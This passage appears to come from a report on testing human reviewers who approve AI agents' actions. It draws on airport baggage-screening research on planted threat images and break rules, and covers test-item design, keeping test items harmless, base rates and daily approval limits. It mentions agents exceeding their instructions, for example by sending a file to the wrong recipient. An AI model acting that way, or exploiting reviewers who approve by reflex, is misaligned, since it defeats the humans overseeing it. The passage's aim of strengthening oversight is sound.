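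### Test items in an agent's approval queue

Two proposals from 2026 would apply this method to agent approvals. In one, Hsu and colleagues call it "habituation testing". The software periodically shows reviewers a proposal that is clearly wrong but harmless, and blocks it from taking effect. They want banks to treat the results as evidence of how autonomous an agent is in practice. If reviewers approve everything by reflex, the agent counts as one that handles whole tasks by itself, even if its settings require approval for every important action.

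*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, suggests testing reviewers with invented failures, known bad outputs and replays of past near misses. For past cases, someone with plenty of time first establishes the right answer. The organisation then compares it with what reviewers decide under their normal workload. Replays should be more realistic than invented cases, but they can only test for dangers somebody has already noticed.

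Realistic test items are harder to make for agent reviews than for luggage screening. A gun is forbidden in anyone's bag, but deleting a branch is wrong only if the user wanted to keep it. An organisation that tests reviewers only with commands that wipe a database will learn little about whether they notice an agent exceeding its instructions. A better test would start from the user's actual request and show reviewers an action that departs from it in one detail, such as the recipient of a file.

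A test item must also have no real effect, as in Anthropic's experiment. The software should keep the test request away from the agent and from any system that could carry it out. It also has to discard every consequence of the answer. If a developer clicks "don't ask again" on a test item, the software must not save a rule that allows the dangerous command. After the test, the developer still has to answer the agent's real request, just as a baggage screener examines the bag again.

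Testing can also change the catch rate it is meant to measure. Suppose one real request in 1,000 is dangerous and the company adds one test item per 100 requests. Dangerous-looking requests become about 11 times as common, and ten out of eleven are tests. Reviewers may catch more than they would without the tests, in which case the measured rate wouldn't apply if testing stopped. They may also start to treat danger as a sign of a test. Buser and colleagues warn that screeners who see only projected threats may assume a bag is safe once the system reports that nothing was projected. They recommend adding frequent covert tests so that screeners also expect real objects.

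Tests also take up some of the reviewers' attention. If each takes 20 seconds, one test per 100 requests adds only about three minutes per 1,000 requests. Short runs of frequent tests take more time. Developers may also resent being tricked. The airport's screeners knew that the system was monitoring them, and a company could tell its developers the same without revealing which requests are tests.

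### Limiting the reviewer's load

Reid and colleagues also propose a maximum number of reviews per person for each risk level and time period. If requests exceed it, the company should slow the agents down, pause the less important ones or add reviewers.

European airports limit how long screeners may examine X-ray images. After 20 minutes, screeners must take a break or do another job. Buser (2023) reports in *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints* that the rule probably comes from laboratory studies of vigilance. In her own laboratory experiment, 71 professional screeners worked for an hour, some with a break every 20 minutes and some without breaks. Neither group became worse at telling dangerous bags from harmless ones, but those without breaks reported more distress. At least one image in eight in the experiment contained a threat,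 far more than at an airport.

The pace of review may matter more than the length of a session. In an earlier study of screening sessions of up to 30 minutes, the share of projected threats that screeners caught fell by two percentage points over time, but only when they examined more than about 5.4 images a minute. Buser's four-month airport trial found the same pattern. A company that limits sessions to 20 minutes but sends reviewers more requests in each one could therefore make detection worse.

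A company can use reading time to set a first daily limit on approvals per developer. Volunteers using the consequence screen tested by Hossain and colleagues took a median of 33 seconds per request, so a developer with half an hour a day for approvals could read about 54. The company could randomly assign some teams a limit of 50 and others a limit of 25, and compare their catch rates on the same test items. If the teams with the limit of 25 catch clearly more, the limit of 50 was too high. If both groups catch about 15%, a lower limit probably won't fix the problem, and the company shouldn't count on those approvals to stop a dangerous action.
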